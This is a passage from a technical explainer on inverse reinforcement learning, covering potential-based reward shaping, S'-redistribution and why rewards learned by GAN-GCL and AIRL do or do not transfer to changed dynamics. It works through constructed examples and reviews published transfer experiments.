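The definition constrains only the policies that result from r', not the values r' assigns. Whether a reward satisfies it also depends on the set 𝒯. The advantage satisfies it when 𝒯 contains only the training dynamics, but not when 𝒯 also includes the town with the barrier.

In the soft-optimal setting, the two policies are equal exactly when the Q-values differ by an amount that is the same for every action in a state:

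Q_{r',T}(s,a) = Q_{r,T}(s,a) − c(s)

This definition is strict. Doubling the true reward does not change which action is best, but it makes a soft-optimal agent choose that action more often, so at a fixed temperature the doubled reward is not disentangled. The definition is also binary, so a reward that lowers the new agent's return by 1% is disqualified just like one that makes the agent fail completely. Fu and colleagues leave a graded version to future work, and the transfer loss that Villin and colleagues use provides one.

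### Potential shaping

A reward can be wrong at every step and still be fully disentangled. The main reason is a theorem from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, in which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied which extra rewards a designer can add to speed up learning without changing what the agent ends up doing.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate the danger with a simulated bicycle. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To help, the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. The bicycle then gets more reward by riding in circles than by reaching the goal, because it collects the 3 again on every lap. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when their bicycle agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

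The remedy is to give each state a potential Φ(s), which can be any number, and to add only differences of potential:

r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

If the potentials along the road are 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still earns 3, but a move back loses 3 and a lap earns nothing extra. The theorem is that r and r' have the same optimal policies for any Φ.

For the proof, subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for r, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the expectation:

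Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max over a' of {Q(s',a') − Φ(s')} ]

This is the Bellman equation for r', and its solution is Q − Φ. The value of every action in state s drops by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove the same relation for the soft Q-function in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, so soft-optimal policies don't change either.

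Adding up the shaping terms along a run shows the same thing. The γΦ(s') from one step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, so after infinitely many steps only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The agent cannot influence this amount. Skalse and Abate point out that the result holds for every trajectory and every transition function.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, potential shaping is the only additive change certain to preserve the optimal policies. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that this converse assumes "complete" dynamics. The notes also trace potential shaping to work by Porteus in 1975.

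As Klassen notes, the ideal potential for speeding up learning is the optimal value function V. It makes every optimal value zero, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead. Choosing Φ = V and averaging over the next state gives

r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a)

So the single-step discriminator learns the true reward plus the most helpful possible shaping for the training environment. Unlike potential shaping, which is safe under any dynamics, the advantage is not safe when the dynamics change because it averages over next states, as a small example can show.

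### A blocked route

In this constructed example, an agent starts in state S, where it can go Left or Right. Left leads to the goal through state N (for "near"), and Right leads there through F1 and then F2 (for "far"). The agent has no choices after S. On the step after it reaches the goal, it receives a reward of 1 and the run ends. Every other step gives 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and there is no entropy bonus.

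Counting steps back from the goal gives the training values. V is 1 at the goal, 0.9 at N and F2, and 0.81 at S and F1. Going Right from S has value 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The advantages at S are therefore 0 for Left and 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.081 for Right, and the advantages in all other states are 0.

Now a barrier blocks the road from N to the goal, so an agent at N stays there forever. The table gives each step's score in the altered environment under the true reward, the advantages learned in training, and the reward r + γV(s') − V(s), which keeps the shaping as a function of the next state. V always refers to the values from training, because those are the ones the learner has.

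| Step in the altered environment | True reward | Training advantage A(s,a) | r + γV(s') − V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to N (Left) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N to N, repeated forever | 0 each time | 0 each time | −0.09 each time |
| S to F1 (Right) | 0 | −0.081 | −0.081 |
| F1 to F2, and F2 to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final step at the goal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Discounted total for Left** | **0** | **0** | **−0.81** |
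| **Discounted total for Right** | **0.729** | **−0.081** | **−0.081** |

Right is better under the true reward, with a total of 0.729 against 0 for Left. A new agent trained on the advantages still goes Left and gets stuck at N, because Left totals 0 and Right totals −0.081. With the shaping kept as a function of the next state, Left totals −0.81 and Right totals −0.081, so the agent goes Right. These two totals are the true ones minus V(S), which is 0.81, as the cancellation predicts.

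The two learned rewards give the same score to the step from S to N and differ only at N. There, the advantage uses a next-state value of 1, because in training the road from N led to the goal. The other reward uses the value of the state where the agent actually lands, which is 0.9, so it equals 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. The agent receives this small penalty on every step.

A perfectly optimal expert would never go Right in training, so nobody could measure the −0.081 from its behaviour. A soft-optimal expert at a temperature of 0.05 goes Right on about 17% of runs, and an observer can recover the gap between the two advantages from that frequency. A new agent that copies this expert goes Left on 83% of runs and never gets out. The same agent trained on the true reward would go Left about once in two million runs.

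### What the averaging does

For any pair of environments, we can write down the damage per step. When an agent trains on the old advantage under new dynamics T', its reward differs from a correctly shaped one by

error(s,a) = γ( E_T[V(s')] − E_T'[V(s')] )

This is the training value of the state the action used to lead to, minus the training value of the state it leads to now. At N the error is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09 per step. From S, these errors add up to a false bonus of 0.81 for going Left, more than the open route's true value of 0.729.

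Some changes do no harm under this formula. If a robot's joints get stiffer but each action still leads to states of the same expected value, the error is zero and the advantage still works. The damage is greatest when an action that used to lead somewhere valuable now leads somewhere worthless, for example because a route has been blocked.

Fu and colleagues describe the cause slightly differently. They argue that shaped rewards may not be robust to changes in dynamics, and claim that for a reward r̂(s,a,s') with any nonzero Φ, some pair of environments will break the invariance. Read literally, this claim is too strong, because Ng and colleagues' theorem still applies in the new environment if the shaping term uses the next state that actually occurs.

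The example that Fu and colleagues give immediately afterwards is sound, because it is narrower. It has deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on state and action:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s)

The old transition function T is part of the reward function. When T changes, the reward still uses the potential of the state the action would have led to before the change.

Fu and colleagues give a three-state example in their appendix that supports the same distinction. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. Returning from A gives a reward of +1, returning from B gives −1, and there is no discounting. An action-dependent reward can shift these rewards one step earlier, so that at S, a gives +1 and b gives −1. This is potential shaping with Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = −1 and Φ(S) = 0. If the two actions then swap destinations, the agent still chooses a, which now leads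 to B. Their example ends there, but if we keep the shaping as a function of the next state, a gives −1 after the swap and b gives +1, so the agent chooses correctly.

Skalse and Abate show that potential shaping can change the optimal policy if the new agent discounts differently from the old one, because the shaping terms no longer cancel. In the blocked-route example, suppose the new agent uses a discount factor of 0.4 while the reward still contains the old 0.9. Left then totals −0.06 and Right −0.081, so the agent goes back to the blocked road, although Right still earns more true reward (0.064 versus 0). The terms also don't fully cancel if a time limit cuts a run off after n steps. This leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ), so the agent can gain by ending the run in a state with a high potential.

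### S'-redistribution

Skalse and Abate have a name for the averaging step. Two rewards differ by S'-redistribution under dynamics T if they have the same expected value for every state and action:

E[R₁(s,a,S')] = E[R₂(s,a,S')], with S' drawn from T(·|s,a)

S' denotes the random next state. Suppose an action leads to a bakery or a bank with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 at either place, and another gives 2 at the bakery and 0 at the bank. Both have an expected value of 1, so the choice between them makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected return. If the probability of reaching the bakery rises to 0.9, the expected value of the second reward rises to 1.8, while that of the first stays at 1.

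A soft-optimal policy provably determines the reward only up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Rewards that differ only by these transformations rank all policies in the same order under the training dynamics, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the reward is used in the environment where it was learned. A perfectly optimal expert, who shows only the best actions, leaves more ambiguity. In all but the tiniest environments, the rewards consistent with that expert's behavior can rank the other policies differently.

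Applying both transformations to the true reward gives the advantage. Potential shaping adds γV(s') − V(s), which preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics. S'-redistribution then replaces V(s') with its average under T, so the result is sure to have the same optimal policy only under T.

For a reward that depends only on state and action, the combination is easy to miss. Skalse and Abate observe that neither transformation can do anything interesting to such a reward on its own. S'-redistribution leaves it unchanged, since there is no next state to redistribute over, and potential shaping can only add a constant. Together, however, they allow

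R(s,a) + γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s)

for any Φ at all. A network that takes only s and a as input therefore has no way to represent useful shaping except in its entangled form.

Skalse and Abate use a grid to illustrate how bad S'-redistribution can get. An agent on the grid moves up, down, left or right, and in training the floor is slippery. When the agent tries to go right, it moves right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. They describe two rewards that are equivalent on this floor and opposite on a floor with good grip. The following numbers fit their description.

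| Actual movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | +1 | +2 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, since the second reward gives (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns an average of −1 under both, and trying to go up or down earns 0. An observer therefore couldn't distinguish the two rewards by watching an expert on this floor, however long they watched. Once the floor has grip, the diagonal moves no longer happen, and an agent trained on the second reward goes left when it should go right.

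Giving the network the next state as an extra input is therefore not enough. In the blocked-route example, the step from N to N never happens in training. S'-redistribution puts no limit on the reward for a transition with probability zero, so scores of 0, −0.09 and +5 for that step fit the demonstrations equally well. The correct −0.09 came from the formula r + γV(s') − V(s), which ties the score of an unseen step to values learned elsewhere. AIRL builds this kind of structure into its discriminator and can also restrict the reward term to the current state. Skalse and Abate prove that without some such restriction, a reward learned from behaviour in a single environment cannot be guaranteed to transfer to another.

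### Other failures that look like entanglement

Noisy estimation, which is GAN-GCL's problem, can also cause a poor result in a new environment. This noise shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. For rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories, so four times as many demonstrations roughly halve the bound on the error. Entanglement remains however large n is. The −0.081 in the blocked-route example is exact, so estimation noise can't explain it.

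This guarantee weights the error in each direction by how sharply the training loss curves in that direction. If changing the reward weights in some direction doesn't change the soft-optimal policy, the loss is flat in that direction and the error there adds nothing to the total. Entangled and disentangled versions of a reward differ in exactly such a direction whenever the features can express both. A learner could therefore satisfy the guarantee with almost no measured error and still have a reward strongly entangled with the training dynamics.

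Retraining under the original dynamics reveals when a reward is mostly noise, but it can't detect entanglement, because a precisely estimated advantage is entangled with those dynamics and still passes the test perfectly.

A reward can also be wrong in states that weren't visited during training. The formula f = log π_E holds only at state-action pairs that occur in the data. If the expert almost always goes Left, the data contains few examples of F1 and F2, so the network's scores there are guesses. Demonstrations from more starting points would improve those guesses, but they wouldn't remove the entanglement. They would only make the advantages more accurate, and the advantages in the table were already correct.

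These two problems tend to occur together, since a blocked road also pushes the agent into unfamiliar places. A low transfer score alone could therefore reflect either problem or both. One possible check is to keep the original dynamics and start the new agent in states that the demonstrations don't cover. If it fails there, coverage is at least part of the problem.

The remaining possibility is a wrong model of the expert. Our cyclist might wrongly believe that the bridge takes forty minutes, and so usually take the ring road. An observer who assumes that the cyclist knows the town will infer that the cyclist likes ring roads. Optimizing the learned reward then reproduces the cyclist's habit, which wastes twenty minutes a day under the true reward, even in the original town with unchanged dynamics.

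Skalse and Abate call this misspecification and ask how much of it each standard model can tolerate. If the expert is soft-optimal but the observer assumes the wrong temperature, the learned reward still ranks policies correctly in the training environment. The soft-optimal model tolerates no other error by that standard. A related model, Boltzmann rationality, makes each action's probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q contains no entropy bonuses. The reward learned with this model still identifies the best policies as long as the expert takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. The model of a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no error. None of these models describes people well, because people tend to avoid risk and to discount the future in ways that no constant γ captures.

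This is a smaller worry in simulated benchmarks. When experimenters train the expert on the true reward, a learned reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour also scores well under the original dynamics. With human demonstrators, experimenters would have to consider all four explanations.

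## Is a trajectory-level reward itself entangled?

GAN-GCL learns so badly in practice that its failures are weak evidence about entanglement, so what a perfectly trained version would learn has to be worked out in theory. Fu and colleagues write that GAN-GCL "can presumably learn disentangled rewards" and state that the best possible f(τ) equals the true return plus a constant. The calculation below, which they do not carry out, only partly supports them. If the dynamics are deterministic and the expert does not discount, the best possible f(τ) equals the return plus a constant on every complete run that was possible in training. If chance affects the next state, the best possible f(τ) is entangled.

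### What the ideal score contains

The best trajectory discriminator has odds equal to the expert's probability of producing the run divided by the learner's. Both probabilities contain the same starting-state factor and the same T factors, which cancel. The program normally doesn't know T, so it fills in only the learner's action probabilities, and the odds in its formula are exp f(τ) divided by their product. Setting the two expressions equal gives

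f(τ) = Σₜ log π_E(aₜ|sₜ)

Barde and colleagues prove the corresponding result for ASAF. Carrying it over to GAN-GCL's free score takes only the line of algebra above.

Unlike the single-step score, the trajectory-level score has no term for how often the expert or the learner visits a state, even before the learner matches the expert. Finn, Christiano and colleagues point out that filling in the learner's density makes the optimal discriminator independent of the learner.

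A program with access to the simulator's transition probabilities could fill in the learner's full trajectory density instead. The ideal score would then also include the training dynamics explicitly, through the term Σ log T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ).

For a soft-optimal expert at temperature 1, each log-probability is an advantage, so the ideal f(τ) is the sum of the advantages along the run. This sum need not be entangled, even though each advantage is.

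### Deterministic dynamics

If each action has only one possible outcome and there is no discounting, the advantage of a step is r + V(s') − V(s). Along a run the value terms cancel, as shaping terms do, which leaves

f(τ) = return + V(last state) − V(first state)

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive the discounted version of this identity for the advantages of any policy. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the soft-optimal version for a fixed starting state and shows that the partition function Z equals exp V(s₀). Fu and colleagues' claim is therefore correct in this case, with −V(s₀) as the constant.

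The score ranks two runs correctly if they share a start and an end. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) states the same conditions for sums of advantages, requiring that transitions are deterministic and that both runs start in the same state and end in terminal states. Different starting states do little harm because the agent doesn't choose where it starts, but different end states matter more.

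If the run ends in a terminal state, V(last state) is zero. If a time limit that the expert did not plan for cuts the run short, the score includes the value the last state had in training. Knox and colleagues illustrate the effect with two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In one clip the car is about to crash but has not yet lost any reward, and in the other it escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, but the second has the higher sum of advantages because that sum counts the value of the end state. Including that value helps only while it remains accurate. If a barrier later closes the road out of a state, a run cut off there is still scored as if the road were open.

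### Runs that the old dynamics ruled out

If a deterministic environment changes so that an action leads to a different state, the new transition had probability zero in training. Neither the expert nor the learner could have produced a run containing it, so the discriminator's loss has no term for such a run and does not constrain its score.

Even exact returns would not fully determine the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers a learner that observes the numerical return of every possible run from the starting states. The paper proves that these returns determine the reward up to potential shaping, which is harmless here, and arbitrary changes on transitions the agent could never reach.

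This is a lack of coverage. The training data don't constrain the score on the new run, so it may be badly wrong. With entanglement, the data determine a score that is right only for the old dynamics.

In practice, the score of a new run depends on how the network is built. Finn, Christiano and colleagues define a trajectory's cost as a sum of per-step costs, so their model scores an unseen run by adding up the costs of steps it has seen in other runs. The learned reward is still not unique, as the cyclist example shows. In the original town, each ride has one decision, with a true reward of −1 for the bridge and −3 for the ring road. Finn, Christiano and colleagues' discriminator also learns Z, which absorbs any constant k added to both rewards, so −1 + k and −3 + k fit the rides equally well for every k.

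With the barrier in place, the bridge leads back to the junction and a ride can contain many decisions, so k counts once for each of them. For k below 1, a soft-optimal agent at temperature 1 tries the bridge with probability exp(k − 1) on each visit to the junction:

| Constant k | Reward for bridge and ring road | Probability of trying the blocked bridge |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 and −4 | 14% |
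| 0 (true reward) | −1 and −3 | 37% |
| 0.87 (advantage) | −0.13 and −2.13 | 88% |

The single-step classifier has no separate constant, so its k must be 0.87, the entangled value. The true reward and the advantage both give the trajectory classifier the same loss. In this sense Fu and colleagues' "can" is justified, but which reward the classifier learns depends on the starting weights, the regularisation and other details of training.

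Restricting the per-step rewards to the current state removes some of this freedom, since a state-only reward can't assign value to an action based on where it used to lead. But if every run through one state also passes through a second, the demonstrations determine only the sum of their rewards, and the network can divide that sum between them arbitrarily. The division matters once the dynamics change and the agent can visit one state without the other.

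### When chance affects the next state

With stochastic dynamics, the advantage contains the average value of the next state, while the run continues from the state that actually occurred. The cancellation is therefore incomplete, and each step leaves a remainder:

f(τ) = return + V(last state) − V(first state) + Σₜ ( E[V(next state)] − V(next state) )

The average in the last term uses the training probabilities. Pan and Schölkopf derive the same remainder with the opposite sign and call it luck, the part of the return due to the environment's randomness rather than the agent's actions. The ideal trajectory score is therefore the return minus this luck.

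A classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner should exclude the environment's dynamics, because they are the same for both. If the expert and the learner toss the same coin, the way it lands is no evidence of who tossed it, and only the decision to toss can distinguish them.

This is harmless under the training dynamics because luck averages zero at every step, so the score ranks policies by their expected return. Under new dynamics, what the score counts as luck no longer averages zero, so the expected score at each step has the same error as the single-step advantage.

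### Safe and Risky

This constructed example has one decision, between Safe and Risky, and no discounting. Safe leads to a state with a reward of 6. Risky leads with equal probability to Win, which has a reward of 10, or Lose, which has a reward of 0. The run ends after the agent receives the reward.

The numbers are simplest when the expert's temperature α is close to zero. The expert's log-probabilities are advantages divided by α, so the scores below are α·f(τ) in the limit as α approaches zero. The start has value 6, the value of the better option, and Risky has an average value of 5.

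| Run | Return | Minus value of the start | E[V(next state)] − V(next state) | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | −6 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 0 |
| Risky, then Win | 10 | −6 | 5 − 10 = −5 | −1 |
| Risky, then Lose | 0 | −6 | 5 − 0 = 5 | −1 |

The run that earns the most has a lower score than Safe, and it has the same score as the run that earns nothing.

If Risky always wins, its reward is 10, compared with 6 for Safe. But the learned scores are still −1 for Risky and 0 for Safe, so an agent trained on them chooses Safe and gets 4 less per run than it could. This choice is wrong whenever the probability of winning is above 60%. If the probability falls instead, the same entangled score still leads to the right choice, which is Safe.

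Poor coverage can't explain this failure, because the demonstrations already include the run that the new environment produces. At a temperature of 1, the expert takes Risky on 27% of runs and wins half of those, so that run makes up more than one demonstration in eight. Its score is correct for the old coin, and more data would only make the estimate more precise. A new agent trained on that score at the same temperature still takes Risky 27% of the time, while one trained on the true reward would do so 98% of the time.

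Writing f as a sum of per-step rewards doesn't help. Both Risky runs share their first step and must have equal totals, so the Win and Lose states must receive equal rewards. The true reward doesn't fit because it gives them 10 and 0. A state-only reward doesn't help either. Assigning 0 to the start, 0 to the safe outcome, and −1 to both Win and Lose reproduces every score in the table, but still makes the agent choose Safe when Risky always wins.

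In the cyclist's town, the trajectory classifier favored neither the true reward nor the entangled one, but here it favors the entangled one. The true prizes, 10 for winning and 0 for losing, would explain the expert's choices, but so would prizes of 5 and 5, since the two differ only by S'-redistribution. The classifier's loss is lowest when winning and losing get equal scores, so perfect training rules out the true prizes.

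### Where the claim about the return comes from

If f(τ) were the return plus a constant, as Fu and colleagues state, the winning run would score 4 more than Safe and the reward would transfer. Their claim follows from the expert model in their background section, in which the probability of a run is proportional to exp(return) times its starting-state and T factors. If experts behaved that way, the ideal discriminator would recover the return.

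No expert can behave that way when outcomes are random. In the Safe and Risky example, the three possible runs are Safe, Risky followed by a win, and Risky followed by a loss. Their weights are e⁶, ½e¹⁰ and ½e⁰, so the model predicts that 96% of runs will be Risky followed by a win. But the coin is fair, so no policy can win more than half of its runs.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the problem to how the model values an action. The model uses the logarithm of the average of exp V over next states, which is determined mostly by the best outcome, instead of the average of V. For Risky this gives 9.3 instead of 5, so an agent that acted on it would gamble. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same fault as a bias in the inferred transitions towards favourable outcomes. The primer concludes that the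 model is well-founded only for deterministic dynamics and extends the warning to guided cost learning.

Once the T factors have cancelled, exp(return) no longer correctly describes the expert, so Finn, Christiano and colleagues' remark that the stochastic analysis stays largely the same needs a qualification.

Two theorems by Skalse and colleagues also lead to this conclusion. Even unlimited demonstrations can't rule out S'-redistribution, whereas exact returns rule it out among transitions that can occur. In an environment with random outcomes, returns therefore contain information that demonstrations lack. The ideal discriminator's score depends only on how often the expert produces each run, so it can't in general reveal the returns. Skalse and colleagues don't discuss GAN-GCL, and applying their theorems to it is an inference.

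### An expert who discounts

Fu and colleagues derive AIRL without discounting "for simplicity", but their problem definition has a discount factor below 1. This matters for a trajectory score even when nothing is random. A classifier compares how often runs occur, so its ideal score is still the plain sum of log π_E, with every step weighted equally. Each advantage is now r + γV(s') − V(s), and adding these up for a run that ends in a terminal state gives

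f(τ) = undiscounted return − V(first state) − (1 − γ) · (sum of V over the states in between)

The last term subtracts a fraction of the training value of each state along the way, so the score no longer equals the return plus a constant.

The trajectory score can also misrank runs by the expert's own standard. Suppose γ = 0.9 and two runs each contain one mistake. The mistake in the first run has an advantage of −0.10 and happens on the first step. The mistake in the second has an advantage of −0.15 and happens ten steps later. The trajectory score is higher for the first run, but the expert would prefer the second, because its later mistake lowers the discounted return from the start by only about 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the early one.

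Weighting each log-probability by γᵗ would restore the cancellation. The primer defines a discounted likelihood of this kind but notes that it isn't a normalised probability distribution. There is therefore no reason to expect a discriminator that compares real frequencies to converge to it. An engineer could apply the weights afterwards if the network had learned log π_E separately for each step, but training on whole runs determines only the sum of these values over each run.

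The luck term probably matters little for Fu and colleagues' simulated robots, because physics simulators normally compute one next state for each state and action. In these simulations, a perfectly trained GAN-GCL would still have trouble with the discount, time limits that cut runs short, and above all a changed maze or body that makes new transitions possible.

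## What happened when learned rewards were used in changed environments?

Fu and colleagues ran three transfer experiments. In each, AIRL's reward with the current state as its sole input was the only learned reward that trained a useful policy after the environment changed.

AIRL uses a single-step discriminator, but it splits the score into two learned functions:

f(s,a,s') = g + γh(s') − h(s)

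The function h acts as a potential, and g is the reward that the experimenter keeps after training. In the state-action version, g takes both s and a as inputs, while in the state-only version it takes only s, which leaves h to absorb the shaping. Fu and colleagues tested state-action and state-only versions of both AIRL and GAN-GCL in the two control tasks. Every expert was a policy trained on the true reward.

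### Random decision processes

The first experiment is small enough for an experimenter to inspect the whole learned reward. Fu and colleagues generated decision processes with 16 states, 4 actions and random transition probabilities. The agent always starts in state 1. Any action in state 0 earns a reward of 1, and actions in other states earn nothing, so the true reward depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues used tables of numbers instead of neural networks and found policies by soft value iteration, which applies the soft Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle.

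State-only AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, while state-action AIRL recovered a shaped advantage. Fu and colleagues then drew new transition probabilities and trained a new policy on each reward. The policy trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, but the one trained on the state-action reward was only marginally better than choosing actions at random.

Complete entanglement would produce about that result. A soft-optimal agent trained on the old advantages repeats the old policy, which favours actions that used to lead towards state 0. When the transition probabilities are redrawn, those actions are no more likely than any others to lead there. Noise is a less likely explanation, because the state-action reward has only 64 entries to learn and the state-only version succeeded on the same task.

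This is the clearest case of entanglement in the paper, but also an extreme one. The new random table changes the consequences of every action, whereas closing a bridge leaves the rest of the town as it was. Fu and colleagues show the transfer result as a learning curve and don't state how many random processes they tried.

### A moved wall and a disabled ant

In the second experiment, a point mass has to reach a goal in a small two-dimensional maze. During training, it must go left around a wall. In the test maze, the wall has moved and blocks that route, so the point mass must go right.

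The third experiment changes the agent's body. The expert is a simulated four-legged ant that runs forwards with its body turned sideways. For the test, Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank two of its front legs. With state-only AIRL, the disabled ant learned to turn to face forwards and then crawl on its two hind legs.

The table gives the true reward that each new policy earned in the altered environment, averaged over five runs. Higher is better.

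| Method | Inputs to the learned reward | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy copied without retraining | None | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | None | −8.45 | 315.5 |

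The GAIL row is a useful reference point because it shows how well the old behaviour performs in the new environment, without testing a learned reward. In the maze, the copied policy scored −29.9 and the policy trained on AIRL's state-action reward scored −31.2. If that reward is close to the old advantages, the two should score about the same. Fu and colleagues also report that the state-action agents tried to take the old, blocked path.

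State-only AIRL came within 0.4 points of the true reward in the maze. On the ant it succeeded only partly, scoring 130.3, about two fifths of the 315.5 achieved with the true reward. That fraction assumes a baseline of zero, which we can't check because the table doesn't include a random policy. Measured from state-action AIRL's score of −41.4, state-only AIRL closed just under half of the gap to the true reward's score. This is still a large improvement, because none of the other methods got the ant to move forwards at all.

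### Noise or entanglement?

The table includes AIRL and GAN-GCL with and without the action as an input to the reward, which gives a rough test of why GAN-GCL failed. Removing the action raised AIRL's score by 22 points in the maze and by 172 on the ant. It changed GAN-GCL's scores by less than 2 points, down in the maze and up on the ant. If entanglement had been the only problem with GAN-GCL's reward, removing the action should have raised its scores too. More likely, the reward was too poorly estimated to train a policy for either task, whatever its inputs.

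The maze scores also support this reading. An agent that repeated the old route would score about −30, as the copied GAIL policy did, but GAN-GCL's agents did worse, scoring about −40. Fu and colleagues include state-action GAN-GCL among the methods that learned to follow the old path, but that description fits AIRL's −31.2 better than GAN-GCL's −40.2.

This inference assumes that a well-estimated GAN-GCL reward would have benefited from the restriction. That assumption fails in the Safe and Risky example, but it is reasonable for these two tasks because their dynamics probably involve little chance. Even so, GAN-GCL's reward may still have been entangled, since noise this severe would hide entanglement.

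AIRL's linear reward term also had far fewer ways to overfit than GAN-GCL's two-layer network. If the ant's state includes its forward speed, a linear reward can express "move forwards" with a single weight. We can't tell how much of AIRL's advantage came from classifying single steps and how much from the simpler reward. In either case, GAN-GCL's problem would be in estimating the reward.

The table lacks one control, a new policy trained on each frozen reward in the *unaltered* environment. Fu and colleagues say in the text that GAN-GCL performed poorly even in the original task, and their imitation benchmark shows the same. But the benchmark results are for the policy trained alongside the reward, and a new policy could do better or worse.

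These results also warrant caution because each of the two control tasks has only one altered version. In 2026, Villin and colleagues scored learned rewards on 1,000 unseen dynamics, although in much smaller environments. The table also doesn't show how much the five runs varied, and the experts were simulated, so their demonstrations contained no human error.

It is also unclear whether a state-only reward suited these tasks. Fu and colleagues don't give the true reward for the maze or the ant, even in their appendix on experimental details. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), which includes experiments in a point maze, describes a true reward that depends on the current state and action. If that also holds for the maze here, leaving out the action-dependent part evidently mattered little, given the score of −8.82. It may matter more for the ant, because locomotion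 tasks often penalize effort, and an agent trained without that penalty would tend to waste energy. This could account for some of the missing 185 points, but the table isn't enough to distinguish this effect from ordinary estimation error.

### A second test of the maze

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) repeats the maze experiment, adds the missing control, and reports much worse results for AIRL. The experimenters trained AIRL five times on 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations, using an existing open-source implementation, and kept the best run. For each frozen reward, they trained nine policies from scratch in the original maze and nine in the altered one. As in Fu and colleagues' version, a policy trained in the original maze runs straight into the moved wall.

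For comparison, they also learned rewards from two other kinds of data. Regression fits a network directly to the true reward's values. Preference comparison trains a network on labels that identify which of two short clips has the higher true reward. All scores in the table are true returns.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, original maze | New policy, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|
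| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Regression | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparison | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |

The policies trained alongside AIRL's rewards solved the original maze about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on those same rewards failed even with the wall in its original position. Entanglement can't explain this failure, because the dynamics hadn't changed.

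Fu and colleagues describe a likely cause in their appendix. Early in training, the learner wanders around the maze and the discriminator learns to score that wandering low. Once the learner stops wandering, the discriminator no longer trains on examples of it, and its low scores for wandering can be lost as its weights change. The final reward is then reliable only near the final policy, so it is unreliable for a new agent, which begins by wandering. Fu and colleagues kept samples from the previous 20 iterations to reduce this problem.

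The paper on the second maze test suggests a similar explanation: AIRL's rewards are reasonable on the transitions made by the policy learned alongside them, but not on the different transitions a new policy makes while it learns.

They also measured the error in the rewards without training any policies, using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. Potential shaping and changes of scale don't affect this distance. On transitions from a randomly acting agent, the distance from the true reward was 0.04 for regression and 0.07 for preference comparison, but 0.57 for state-only AIRL and 0.78 for state-action AIRL. Harmless shaping therefore can't explain the state-only reward's large distance from the true reward.

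A hand-made reward called Mirage shows that checking a learned reward against the demonstrations alone can miss such an error. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where the expert almost never goes and where Mirage is higher than at the goal. On the expert's transitions, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward is only 0.00005, yet new policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 in the original maze.

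State-only AIRL succeeded in one version of the maze and failed in the other, plausibly because the experiments used different functions for g. The 2020 experiment used a network with two hidden layers, while Fu and colleagues used a linear function. Regression and preference comparison used networks of the same size as AIRL's and transferred well, so a network of that size can represent a good reward for this maze. But their training data covered many more kinds of movement than AIRL's, and a linear function leaves less room for error where data is missing. The two AIRL experiments also differed in their reinforcement learning algorithm and other settings, which could have affected the results.

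The second test isn't a fully tuned replication either. It was meant to evaluate EPIC, so the experimenters kept most of AIRL's default settings but tuned the other two methods. They did use AIRL's best run out of five, because its results varied so much. The failure still shows that removing the action from AIRL's inputs doesn't guarantee a reusable reward, even in an unchanged environment.

### New starting points and new goals

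*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) changed the agent's start or goal position and kept the dynamics fixed. Every method it compared learned a state-only reward. The failures therefore can't come from changed dynamics, and they show how a state-only reward can fail for lack of coverage.

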